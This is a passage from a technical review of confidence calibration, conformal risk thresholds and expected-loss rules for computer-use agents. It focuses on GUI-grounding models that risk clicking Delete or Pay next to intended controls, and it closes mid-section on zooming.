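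Training with a safe reward can still involve a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes this trade-off in earlier methods to conflicting gradients, meaning that the two goals push the model's weights in different directions.

Developers can also choose which way the confidence errs. Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence and others that do the reverse, and the trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. Leaning towards underconfidence is attractive for an agent that can send money. But although none of the rewards gave the models an incentive to fail on purpose, the most cautious one cut accuracy on the easier maths problems of one dataset from 53% to 33%.

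Using confidence in a training reward doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* trains a grounding model without labelled targets by treating the model's most confident click as the correct answer. Sampled clicks within a set distance of it earn 1, and the rest earn 0. If the most confident click is wrongly on Delete, this reward trains the model to click near Delete more often. The model would then appear more confident in its mistake, whether confidence is measured by its probabilities or by how closely its sampled clicks agree.

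### New software and repeated questions

Calibration learned on one kind of task carries over only partly to others. Damani and colleagues trained models on questions about supplied text passages. On questions of the same kind, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.37 for ordinary reinforcement learning, at nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On six unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's average ECE was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning but still far too large to trust a stated 95%. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68. If clicks behave like text answers, which may not be true, an agent's stated confidence in unfamiliar software would still give some indication of which clicks are riskier, but it would be wrong about how risky they are.

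A model can also state different confidences for the same click. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that models stated different confidences in responses that gave the same answer. *HyperClick* checked for this by fixing each click and sampling its confidence eight times. The average variance on ScreenSpot-Pro was about 0.02, which the paper describes as very low. But that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, so a click with an average confidence of 0.85 could easily pass a threshold of 0.90 on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent should turn off random sampling when generating the confidence or average several samples.

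*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses the spread of sampled answers as the confidence score instead of a stated number. Its training rewards correct answers for agreeing with one another and wrong answers for disagreeing. For clicks, this could address the main weakness of sample dispersion, which is that a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample.

### Confidence for every step of a phone task

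In *OS-Kairos*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to rate each of its actions from 1 to 5 and hand over control when the rating fell below a threshold. They used labelled examples instead of rewards. An existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, attempted tasks on real phones while GPT-4o, helped by a program that reads screen layouts, rated every step. Cheng and colleagues checked and refined the recordings, then fine-tuned the agent to produce both the action and its rating.

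Training clearly changed when the agent asked for help. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which was only prompted to ask, had a 0% success rate at doing so, compared with 86.9% for the trained agent, OS-Kairos. On OS-Kairos's own test set, a little over 70% of its handovers were justified, so up to three in ten interrupted the helper for a step the agent would have got right. Of the steps it took without help, 96.4% were correct, or about one error in 28 steps.

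OS-Kairos's reported task success of 88.2%, against 14.3% for OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, appears to include the steps that the helper carried out. In a trial with 50 instructions on real phones, OS-Kairos's success depended heavily on the helper. It completed 32% of the tasks when GPT-4o took over the uncertain steps and 70% when a person did, while OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 26% alone.

Another weakness is that the grades describe where OS-Atlas-Pro-7B failed according to GPT-4o, which itself got only 76% of the steps right on these tasks. Cheng and colleagues used the same recordings to train other models, some with as few as 2 billion parameters, so these models learned to predict another agent's mistakes. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it scores the model's own current answers. Damani and colleagues suspect their method's calibration generalizes better partly because it has to keep up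 with a changing model.

Neither HyperClick's reward nor the OS-Kairos grades account for the consequences of a mistake. HyperClick's confidence target is zero whether a missed click lands on Delete or on the empty gap beside it, so the training doesn't teach the model to be more careful near Delete. Any extra caution there has to come from the rule for acting on the stated confidence.

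## Can a confidence threshold guarantee a low rate of wrong clicks?

*SafeGround* presents a method for choosing the confidence threshold in selective prediction so that the error rate among accepted clicks stays below a limit set by the user. The statistics are sound for a single threshold tested on enough labelled clicks. However, the strictest limit in the published experiments was 34%, which allows about one accepted click in three to be wrong.

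### From ten samples to one score

SafeGround asks the model for the same click ten times, using random sampling. It divides the screen into patches 14 pixels square and calculates the share of samples that fall in each patch. It drops any patch whose share is 30% or less of the largest share, and joins remaining patches that touch along an edge into regions. A region's score is the average share of its patches.

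Suppose seven samples land on the centre of the Archive icon in the mail list and three on the centre of Delete. Each group falls into one patch and an empty patch lies between them, so there are two regions, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3. SafeGround calculates three measures of dispersion from these:

- Ambiguity compares the two leading regions: 1 − (0.7 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.43.
- Normalized entropy measures how evenly the samples spread over all regions: −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) / ln 2 = 0.88.
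- Concentration deficit is the chance that two random draws from the samples fall in different regions: 1 − (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.42.

The combined score gives the concentration deficit a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, so here it is 0.51.

Small changes in the samples can change this score a lot. The table shows the results of applying the published formulas to other sets of ten clicks in the mail list. In these calculations, the patch grid starts at the left edge of the screen, and entropy counts as zero when there is only one region.

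| Where the ten samples land | Regions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on the centre of Archive | 1 | 0.02 |
| 8 on the centre of Archive, 2 on the centre of Delete | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 on the centre of Archive, 3 just inside Delete | 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 on the centre of Archive, 3 on the centre of Delete | 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 on each centre | 2 | 0.70 |

In the second row, the filter removes Delete because its patch has only a quarter of Archive's share, so the score is almost as low as it would be with perfect agreement. In the third row, the three clicks at pixel 1833 fall in the patch next to Archive's centre, so SafeGround merges them with the clicks on Archive.

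The second row is more worrying because SafeGround picked the final click at random from the ten samples in its experiments. An agent that did the same would click Delete one time in five, despite a score that suggests near certainty. Clicking inside the leading region instead would avoid this error.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82 for six open grounding models. It beat the average token probability by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four models where the two could be compared, but that baseline is weak because it includes the formatting tokens. The three measures are not equally useful. For Holo1.5-7B, the concentration deficit alone matched the combined score at 0.75. For GUI-Actor-2VL-7B, ambiguity alone scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

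More random sampling can also make the score more informative. For the smaller Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC rose from 0.68 at a sampling temperature of 0.3 to 0.81 at 1.0. SafeGround acknowledges that the score may be less informative for models whose answers hardly vary.

### How labelled clicks set the threshold

A score of 0.51 doesn't mean a 51% chance of error, so a developer has to measure how scores relate to errors on a calibration set, which is a collection of instructions with known targets. The agent predicts a click for each instruction, and the developer records the click's score and whether it hits the target. Each candidate threshold accepts n of these clicks, of which x are wrong.

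The observed error rate, x errors in n clicks, may be low by luck. SafeGround therefore uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, a standard result from 1934. For 95% confidence, this is the highest true error rate that would still produce x or fewer errors in n clicks at least 5% of the time. If there are no errors, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. A threshold passes if its bound is no higher than the user's limit.

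The number of clicks needed grows quickly as the limit tightens.

| Limit on the error rate | Accepted clicks needed with no errors | Accepted clicks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Only clicks that pass the threshold count towards these totals. If the threshold withholds half of all clicks, a developer needs about 600 labelled clicks to certify a wrong-click rate of at most 1%, and all 299 or so that pass must be correct.

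SafeGround calibrated on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro, about 316 clicks, for its main results. Holo1.5-7B hits about 52% of the targets, so roughly 166 of those clicks would be correct. Even a perfect uncertainty score, which accepted exactly those 166, could not have certified an error rate below 1.8%.

The guarantee means that if a developer repeated the calibration many times with fresh clicks, the chosen threshold should keep the true error rate within the limit in at least 95% of the repetitions. In the rest, the error rate may exceed the limit. *SafeGround* claims on its project page that it "keeps the executed actions strictly within that limit", which is stronger than the mathematics supports.

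### The cost of trying many thresholds

The Clopper–Pearson calculation applies to a threshold fixed before seeing the calibration results. SafeGround's algorithm instead tries the score of every calibration click as a threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level and keeps the largest that passes. Each threshold that is too loose can pass by luck. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same clicks, so the risk of a false pass rises less than this, but the 5% figure no longer follows from the proof.

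The SafeGround paper describes its method as an application of Learn Then Test, a general framework for this kind of calibration. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as a multiple-testing problem and gives several ways to handle it. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of thresholds tried. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from strictest to loosest. Each test can use the full 5%, provided the search stops at the first failure. SafeGround's algorithm uses neither safeguard, and it accepts any threshold that passes, even after earlier ones have failed.

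*COIN* (2025), a related method for answering questions, also picks the largest passing threshold. Its justification is that the error rate nearly always rises as the threshold loosens. This is often true, but the error rate can fall if a model's most certain clicks include mistakes that it repeats in every sample and the clicks with slightly higher uncertainty scores are mostly correct. Even if the error rate always rose, the problem would remain, because a search that continues past failures can still test many unsafe thresholds.

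A proper correction for testing several thresholds requires a manageable number of extra labelled clicks. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses a binary search that tests about log₂ n thresholds and divides the allowed failure probability among them. With 1,000 labelled clicks, that means ten tests, and certifying a 1% error rate would require 528 accepted clicks without an error, instead of 299 for a single test.

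Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, adapted fixed-sequence testing to small calibration sets. The method fixes the thresholds using separate training data and skips those that would accept too few examples to certify anything. Balaji tested it on written reasoning by seven language models, with the error limit set at three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate. It accepted 16% of answers on average, compared with 5% under a Bonferroni correction. A developer with plenty of labels can more simply choose a threshold using half of them and test only that threshold on the other half.

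The missing correction may not have done much harm in SafeGround's experiments. SafeGround split the clicks into calibration and test sets 100 times, and the average error rate on the test clicks stayed below the limit for every model. But the average doesn't show how many of the 100 splits had an error rate above the limit, which would test the 95% claim more directly.

### What the threshold achieved

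SafeGround's main experiment used an open model's clicks when they passed the threshold and sent the rest to Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model from Google. Gemini alone hit 53.3% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets. The table shows four of the six open models at the strictest limit reported for each.

| Open model | Accuracy alone | Strictest limit reported | Accuracy with handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4% | 34% | 58.7% |
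| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8% | 34% | 55.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6% | 34% | 53.7% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9% | 46% | 53.1% |

Holo1.5-7B and Gemini together hit 58.66% of the targets, against 52.41% and 53.28% alone. This is possible because the two models miss different targets, and the score is used to send Gemini many of the clicks that Holo would have missed. But the pair still missed 41% of the targets, more than the 34% limit. That limit is guaranteed only for the clicks that Holo kept, not for those that Gemini made.

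The gain over the stronger model also depends on the two models being similarly accurate. GPT-6 Astra hits 93.2% of these targets. If it replaced Gemini, letting Holo keep a group of clicks with an error rate near 34% would probably make the system less accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, leaving cost as the only reason to use Holo.

SafeGround answers the complaint that 34% is too loose by noting that some wrong clicks have low uncertainty, so no threshold can separate them from the correct ones. When this makes a stricter limit unattainable, the calibration shows it before deployment, which the paper regards as a fail-safe. This is a fair defence of the procedure, since refusing to certify a threshold is better than certifying a bad one, but it doesn't make the resulting agent safe enough to handle payments.

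Strict limits are hard to reach partly because of how the score is designed. Under the published formulas, the lowest possible score is 0.02, and a click gets it whenever nine or ten of its samples fall in the same patch. Even the strictest threshold must accept all of these clicks. If 30% of them are wrong, 30% of the clicks accepted at that threshold are wrong, and labelling more examples won't change this. The developer needs a score that separates repeated mistakes from repeated successes, such as one from a probe on the model's hidden states.

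Balaji points out that the guarantee counts every refusal to certify a threshold as a success. If a limit is so strict that only 5% of calibrations produce a passing threshold, all of those thresholds could have true error rates above the limit without violating the 95% guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, 0.5% of calibrations produced a passing threshold, and 52% of those thresholds had true error rates above the limit. Most such failures in the simulations were small, exceeding the limit by a median of 4% to 12% of its value. Still, if a developer keeps drawing new calibration sets until one passes, that set probably passed by luck.

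### A safe distance around the click

A guarantee can also cover the position of the target. Kumar and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin for new predictions. They measured how far each calibration click landed from the centre of the target box, then found the radius that included 90% of the clicks. A disk of this radius around a new click should contain the target's centre about 90% of the time. An agent could then refuse to click whenever another control lies inside the disk.

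For this to work in the mail list, the disk's radius must be under 20 pixels, because the centre of Archive is 20 pixels from the nearest edge of Delete. For the four open models, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. The largest disk is over 3,000 pixels wide, which is most of the width of a 3,840-pixel screen.

The disks are this large because the models miss between 42% and 73% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so a radius that covers 90% of the clicks has to include many distant misses. Large targets also widen the disks, especially on ScreenSpot-v2, because a correct click near the end of a long button can be far from its centre.

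Kumar and colleagues also tried adjusting the radius to the uncertainty of each click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this reduced the average radius from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and from 1,124 to 900 for the larger Qwen model. Both averages are still far too large to separate two neighbouring buttons.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro, the fixed disks also contained the target's centre slightly less often than intended, at rates of 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% instead of 95%, 90% and 80%. Kumar and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the calibration clicks and the test clicks. These shortfalls are a reason to check the coverage on new clicks before relying on it.

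### One per cent overall can mean half of all deletions

Both kinds of guarantee are averages over all clicks. Suppose an agent makes 505 accepted clicks in the mail list, 500 meant for Archive and five for Delete. Five of the Archive clicks land on Delete, and the rest of the 505 are correct. The overall error rate is 5/505, or 0.99%, which is within a 1% limit, but half of the ten clicks that landed on Delete were mistakes.

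This happens because intended deletions are rare and Archive clicks are common. If even a small fraction of Archive clicks land on Delete by mistake, they can equal or outnumber the intended Delete clicks. The same could happen with any rarely used control next to a commonly used one.

To protect Delete separately, a developer would need to calibrate by group, treating clicks on Delete as a separate population with its own limit. The agent would first have to recognise which control lies under a proposed click. The developer would also need far more data. If 2% of accepted clicks land on Delete, it takes about 15,000 accepted clicks to collect the 299 needed to certify a 1% limit, and about 150,000 to collect the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The four main benchmarks contain only 8,896 instructions in total.

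The calibration set must contain Archive and Delete instructions in roughly the proportions that the agent will meet in use. A set of 299 instructions that all ask for Delete would not be valid, because it would leave out the cases where the agent is asked to click Archive but clicks Delete, which are the errors the developer wants to prevent.

A developer can more easily measure how often an instruction meant for a neighbouring control ends in a click on Delete, because they can collect examples on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up. If they tested 2,995 such instructions and none led to a click on Delete, this error rate would be at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The bound holds only for similar instructions and layouts.

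Learn Then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, can handle several error limits at once by testing a threshold separately against each one. For example, the limits could be 1% for all clicks and 0.1% for those that land on Delete. A single threshold that meets the stricter limit might withhold many harmless clicks, so a separate threshold for each group of clicks may work better. Kumar and colleagues left calibration by group for later work, and SafeGround calibrates one threshold for all clicks.

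### New software and repeated attempts

The guarantee assumes that future clicks come from the same mix as the calibration clicks. A new application can break this assumption. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 88.3% of targets on ScreenSpot-v2 but 15.2% on UI-Vision. A threshold calibrated on ScreenSpot-v2 offers no guarantee on UI-Vision.

Balaji measured this problem on text by calibrating thresholds on school maths problems and applying them to questions about science, common sense and logic. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 cases where it was easier. In the median case, accepted answers were wrong 94% as often as all answers to the new questions, so the threshold barely reduced the error rate. Clicks may behave differently, but SafeGround relies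 on the same assumption that failed here.

The calibration clicks must also be independent. If 299 clicks come from the same ten toolbars, an icon that the model reliably clicks correctly can contribute dozens of successes, and the set provides much less evidence than 299 independent clicks would. Balaji used only one answer per problem in each calibration for this reason. A developer could likewise use one click per screen, or keep whole applications out of the calibration set and test on those.

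Retrying can undermine the guarantee even when the software stays the same. An agent that keeps generating new clicks until one passes the threshold tends to accept clicks with misleadingly good scores, while the calibration covered only first attempts. Balaji tested a similar situation by generating up to 32 answers and keeping the one with the best score. For one model, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit. For another model, with a stronger score, the error rate did not rise, so the effect depends on how good the score is. The remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure with the same number of retries that the agent will use.

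The limit applies to each click, so the risk of a wrong click adds up over a long task. Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks in irreversible workflows, including financial ones and those that destroy files.

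## How should the rule change near delete, send and pay controls?

A limit on the rate of wrong clicks counts a mistaken click on Delete the same as a mistaken click on empty space. To protect the user's messages and money, the agent also has to weigh how much harm each mistake could do.

### Click, check or ask

The risk of a click is the sum, over every element it might hit, of the chance of hitting that element times the harm of activating it:

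risk = Σ (chance of hitting the element × loss from activating it)

Suppose the agent estimates that its click in the mail list has a 90% chance of landing on Archive and a 10% chance of landing on Delete. This mail program deletes messages permanently, and the developer has set the loss from a wrong deletion at 100. Interrupting the user to ask is a loss of 2 on the same scale. The user wants to archive the message, so landing on Archive adds no loss. The expected loss from clicking is therefore 0.10 × 100 = 10, five times the loss from asking, so the agent should ask.

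Now suppose the icon next to Archive is Star, which marks a letter as important. Starring a letter by mistake has a loss of 1, so the risk is 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 and the agent should click. The agent's confidence is 90% in both cases, so a rule based on confidence alone must treat them the same and get one wrong.

The developer has to judge how large each loss is, but a rough figure is enough. With a 10% chance of hitting Delete, asking is better than clicking for any loss above 20, so the decision is the same whether the developer sets the loss of a letter at 80 or 120.

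The agent can also check the click before making it. Suppose a check carries a penalty of 0.5, stops 80% of the clicks that would land on Delete and wrongly stops 5% of those that would land on Archive. Whenever the check stops a click, the agent asks the user, who always answers correctly.

| Chance of hitting Delete | Cost of clicking | Cost of checking first | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
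| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 | Click |
| 3% | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2 | Check |
| 10% | 10.0 | 2.8 | 2 | Ask |

With these invented numbers, the agent should click when the chance of hitting Delete is below about 0.8%, check first when it is between about 0.8% and 6.5%, and ask the user when it is higher.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) applied this reasoning to classifiers that may decline to answer. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to decline when confidence is below 1 − (loss from declining ÷ loss from an error). With losses of 2 and 100, the threshold is 98%. When some errors are worse than others, the agent also needs to know how the remaining probability is divided among the other controls. At 95% confidence, it should click if the other 5% is on Star, but not if it is on Delete.

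*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used expected utility to decide when software should interrupt its user. One example was LookOut, a program that read email and could help schedule meetings. It did nothing when the user was unlikely to want help, acted when the user was very likely to want it, and asked in between. Both thresholds depend on how harmful a wrong action would be and how disruptive the interruption would be.

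### The intended button and the one beside it

An agent can press Delete on purpose when it shouldn't, because it has picked the wrong letter or misread the request. Even if the click is almost certain to land on the intended icon, a 5% chance that the user wanted to keep the letter still puts the risk at about 5. An agent can also aim at Archive, which is harmless, and hit Delete instead.

A filter that checks only the intended action misses a click meant for Archive that lands on Delete. *Magentic-UI* (2025), an agent system built around human oversight, marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval and scrolling never does, while clicking a button is a "maybe" that a language model judges. If the judge considers only the description "click the Archive icon", nothing in it indicates that the click could delete something.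 A verifier can miss the same error if it approves a described click before another model converts the description into coordinates, as in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The rule therefore has to cover both the intended action and every element that the click might hit.

Most wrong clicks land on another interface element, so a developer can't assume that a typical miss will land harmlessly on the background. *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 161,640 predictions from ten grounding models on five datasets and used a program that detects interface elements to identify what lay under each wrong click. Depending on the dataset, 74% to 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element, compared with a typical 23% to 39% for clicks spread evenly over the screen. An example of a wrong click on another element is clicking "Pay now" when the instruction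 was to review an invoice.

A misplaced click can hit a dangerous element that isn't next to the target. *ConClick* calls a miss "near" if it falls inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times its width and height. Misses were densest there, but clicks on elements outside the rectangle were the largest group of errors for every model on every dataset. In the mail list, the agent's sum should therefore include the Delete icons in other rows as well as the one beside Archive.

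Near misses can also come from the way a model converts its answer into a point. *Seg2Click* (2026) presents a model that marks a region of the screen and then clicks the centre of that region. In some failures, the region spread across neighbouring alignment buttons or colour swatches, which moved the click off the target.

### What ten samples can show

To calculate the risk, the agent needs the chance of hitting each element. The share of sampled clicks that land on an element is too imprecise an estimate for rare, serious mistakes. If none of ten samples lands on Delete, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of hitting it is still 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If hitting Delete carries a loss of 100, the risk could be as high as 26. Lowering the upper limit to 2%, where clicking and asking have the same expected loss, would take 149 samples per click, with none landing on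 Delete.

A model can repeat the same mistake in every sample, so even thousands of samples would show only how it tends to answer. Different models often share mistakes too. In *ConClick*, when at least two models missed the same target, two or more of them chose the same wrong element 55% to 79% of the time.

Some software provides an accessibility tree, a list of its controls and their positions intended mainly for screen readers. If the list is complete and accurate, a program can look up the control under the proposed point, which removes most of the doubt about what the click will hit.

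Without such a list, the developer can use test clicks with known answers to set a minimum chance of error. Suppose one test click in 200 on small toolbar icons hit a neighbouring icon. The agent could then assume at least a 0.5% chance of hitting Delete, even when all ten samples agree on Archive. The risk is 0.5, so clicking still has the lowest expected loss. But if the neighbour were a button that sends a payment, with a loss of 10,000, the risk would be 50.

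For that button, clicking is better than asking only if the chance of hitting it is below one in 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is that low would take about 15,000 test clicks without an error. Few developers will have that many, so when a mistake would be this serious, the agent should ask even if it is very confident.

### Limiting harm instead of errors

A calibrated threshold can also limit harmful actions directly. In *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates the risk of each action that a phone agent proposes, and the agent carries out only those that score below a threshold. Feng and colleagues note that small, densely packed controls make mis-taps more likely on phones. They choose the threshold using n labelled actions. It is the loosest one for which

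(harmful actions accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit

*CORA* can therefore meet a limit of 1% with 99 labelled actions, if the threshold accepts none of the harmful ones. SafeGround's kind of guarantee requires 299 accepted clicks. *CORA* needs fewer because it limits only the average rate over repeated calibrations, so any single calibration can exceed the limit.

Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the agent holds back. A 1% limit therefore doesn't ensure, as they say it does, that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful without breaking the limit.

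*CORA* labels each action as harmful or not, so a wrong payment counts the same as a minor privacy slip. But the formula also works if each action has a loss between 0 and 1, and it adds up the losses of accepted actions instead of counting the harmful ones. A developer could assign a loss of 1 to a permanent deletion and 0.01 to accidentally starring an item. The limit would then apply to the average loss, which is closer to what the user cares about.

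### Recognising a consequential control

A developer can set losses for the icons in a familiar mail program, but an agent will also meet controls that nobody has rated. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that policy should define which actions are high-impact, tool by tool, instead of leaving the model to guess from the wording of a request. This suits an agent that has separate functions for archiving and deleting. A computer-use agent does both with the same click function, so its policy would have to list individual controls. A model has to estimate the harm for any control that isn't on the list.

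The largest test of this skill is *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which has 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites. Actions with only trivial effects, such as following a link, are labelled SAFE. Minor, reversible actions, such as adding an item to a cart, are LOW. Actions that are irreversible or have significant consequences, such as sending an email or deleting an account, are HIGH.

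GPT-4o caught between 24% and 55% of the HIGH actions, depending on the test set and the form of the input. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of the data raised the share it caught from about 20% to 76% on average. The trained model caught 90% on new websites in familiar fields, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were not in the training data. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for actions that involve money or legal commitments.

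The models also raised false alarms. Some treated a "Checkout" button as HIGH when it only led to another page, or flagged the early steps of a passport application although nothing happens until the user presses Submit. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) calls such buttons "commit-ambiguous". In one of its examples, Send only opens a confirmation screen, and the next button, Confirm, transfers the money. A button's label is therefore weak evidence of what it does.

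Newer models still have trouble when the danger depends on what else is on the screen. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) labelled 324 desktop actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and counted acting on the wrong target as unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, classified 79.9% correctly and, judging by its published scores, caught about 70% of the unsafe actions. It did much worse on actions from tasks with hidden hazards, such as a request to clear YouTube history when the browser also held other history the user would want to keep. When it screened another agent's actions on 45 such tasks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

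A classifier is more useful if it gives a probability instead of a label, because the agent can then include the uncertainty when it calculates expected loss. Suppose a classifier gives an unfamiliar icon a 30% chance of permanently deleting something, with a loss of 100, and a 70% chance of being harmless. The expected loss from pressing the icon is 30. If a click has a 10% chance of hitting it, the expected loss from that click is 3, which is enough to justify asking the user a question if the interruption counts as a loss of 2.

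### When can the user undo it?

The loss from a wrong click depends heavily on whether the user can undo it. If the mail program moves deleted emails to a trash folder, the loss from a wrong deletion might be 5 instead of 100. With a 10% chance of hitting Delete, the risk then falls to 0.5, so the agent should click. If the agent's next step is to empty the trash, the loss goes back up to 100.

Many actions are reversible only for a while. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) used workshops with 12 experts to develop a taxonomy of the effects of phone actions. They began with three levels of reversibility and found them too simple. Some messaging apps let users retract a message only within a couple of minutes, and an order that takes one tap to cancel in the morning may have to be returned by post once it ships. An action can also leave traces after it is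 undone, such as a notification that someone has already read.

Two trained annotators who applied the taxonomy to the same actions chose the same reversibility category only 55.5% of the time, but they agreed 95% of the time on whether an agent should act alone, confirm first or leave the action to the user. Developers may therefore get more consistent labels by asking how much supervision an action requires than by asking whether it is reversible.

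*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full reversal. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Moving an item to a trash folder can meet all three. Sending a message to someone outside fails the last condition, so the paper classes it as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

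In tests of some reversals, small details affected the result. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions tested, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich text editor was lost in all three. Restoring a file from a saved copy also erased a colleague's later edits. An undo command is therefore not enough reason to assume a low loss, and a developer should try the reversal in the software that the agent will use.

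Payments need particular caution. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agent actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents. It lists case notes as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but the refund doesn't cancel an overdraft fee the purchase caused.

### Click tests without harm labels

A brief literature search found no test that counts how often an agent hits delete, send or pay when aiming at something else. Grounding benchmarks don't record what a click does. Some studies grade misses, but only by distance, as Kumar and colleagues do, or by whether the click hit an element, as *ConClick* does. *WebGuard* and *OSGuard* label the consequences of proposed actions, but they don't measure how often clicks miss.

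Tests of whole tasks can hide the difference too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that graders for web agents gave the same score of zero to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked the user's credit card details. Ordinary phone tasks also contain few risky actions. In samples from two widely used datasets, annotators for *From Interaction to Impact* judged that only 1.9% and 7.8% of recorded tasks needed any confirmation or intervention from the user.

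Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, come closest to measuring what a wrong click does. They carried out the clicks of three grounding models on a code-hosting site and an online shop, while a program blocked any request that would have changed data on the server. About one in five clicks outside the target box on the code site, and one in three in the shop, still had the intended effect, for example because they hit a second link to the same page. These clicks do no harm, so the usual accuracy score overstates their danger.

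Yuan and colleagues label the other misses only as having a different outcome and don't rank them by harm. But their program already records when a click triggers the type of request websites normally use to submit changes. Counting the misses that triggered one would give a rough measure of how often a wrong click submits a change.

*WebGuard* could support a more direct test, because its annotators saved a screenshot and each element's position and risk label. A developer could have a grounding model click the roughly 3,800 SAFE and LOW elements and count how many clicks land on a HIGH one. If one click in a thousand did, there would be only about four cases, so the developer would need many more labelled pages to measure the rate precisely.

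## When does zooming in help, and when does it make the click worse?

An agent that is unsure whether to click Archive or Delete can zoom in before asking the user. It crops the screenshot around its proposed click, enlarges the crop and predicts the click again. On small targets, this corrects far more clicks than it spoils. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) reports that for Indeed-UI-32B, a grounding model, a second prediction on a crop corrected 184 wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro and spoiled 42 correct ones, raising accuracy from 73.7% to 82.7%. On larger targets, zooming can spoil more clicks than it corrects.

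### Why small targets get lost

Wang and colleagues describe the size of a target by its token span, which is the number of visual tokens along its shorter side:

token span = shorter side in pixels × display scale ÷ pixels per token

In Qwen3-VL, one token spans 32 pixels. If a program halves the width and height of a large screenshot before the model receives it, a 16-pixel icon spans only 16 × 0.5 ÷ 32 = 0.25 tokens. To span three tokens, the icon would need to be six times its original size. The 24-pixel Archive icon in the mail list spans 0.75 tokens at full scale, so it reaches three tokens at fourfold magnification.

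Wang and colleagues chose three tokens as their goal because accuracy rises steeply up to about that point and slowly afterwards. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on three benchmarks, counting only views that contained the target.

| Token span of the target | Correct clicks |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 33.6% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 61.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 73.7–78.2% |
| 2 to 3 | 89.3% |
| 3 to 4 | 92.8% |
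| 4 to 6 | 93.9% |

Size doesn't explain all of this rise, because most of the small targets come from ScreenSpot-Pro, which is harder in other ways too. A fairer test compares the same instruction before and after a crop. When the crop enlarged a target from under one token to between one and two, accuracy rose by 10.8 points. Accuracy didn't measurably improve for targets that already spanned two tokens.

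Cropping also removes other elements that the model might have clicked, and this accounted for most of the benefit on ScreenSpot-Pro. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the whole screen without cropping it, accuracy barely changed (+0.4 points). Cropping without enlarging added 8.1 points, and enlarging the crop as well added another 2.6. On ScreenSpot-v2, where the targets are larger, cropping without enlarging lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

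In the mail list, a crop removes only distant elements. The Delete icon beside Archive and the Archive icons in neighbouring rows stay in view, so cropping helps less with the mistakes the agent is most likely to make there.

### From the crop back to the screen

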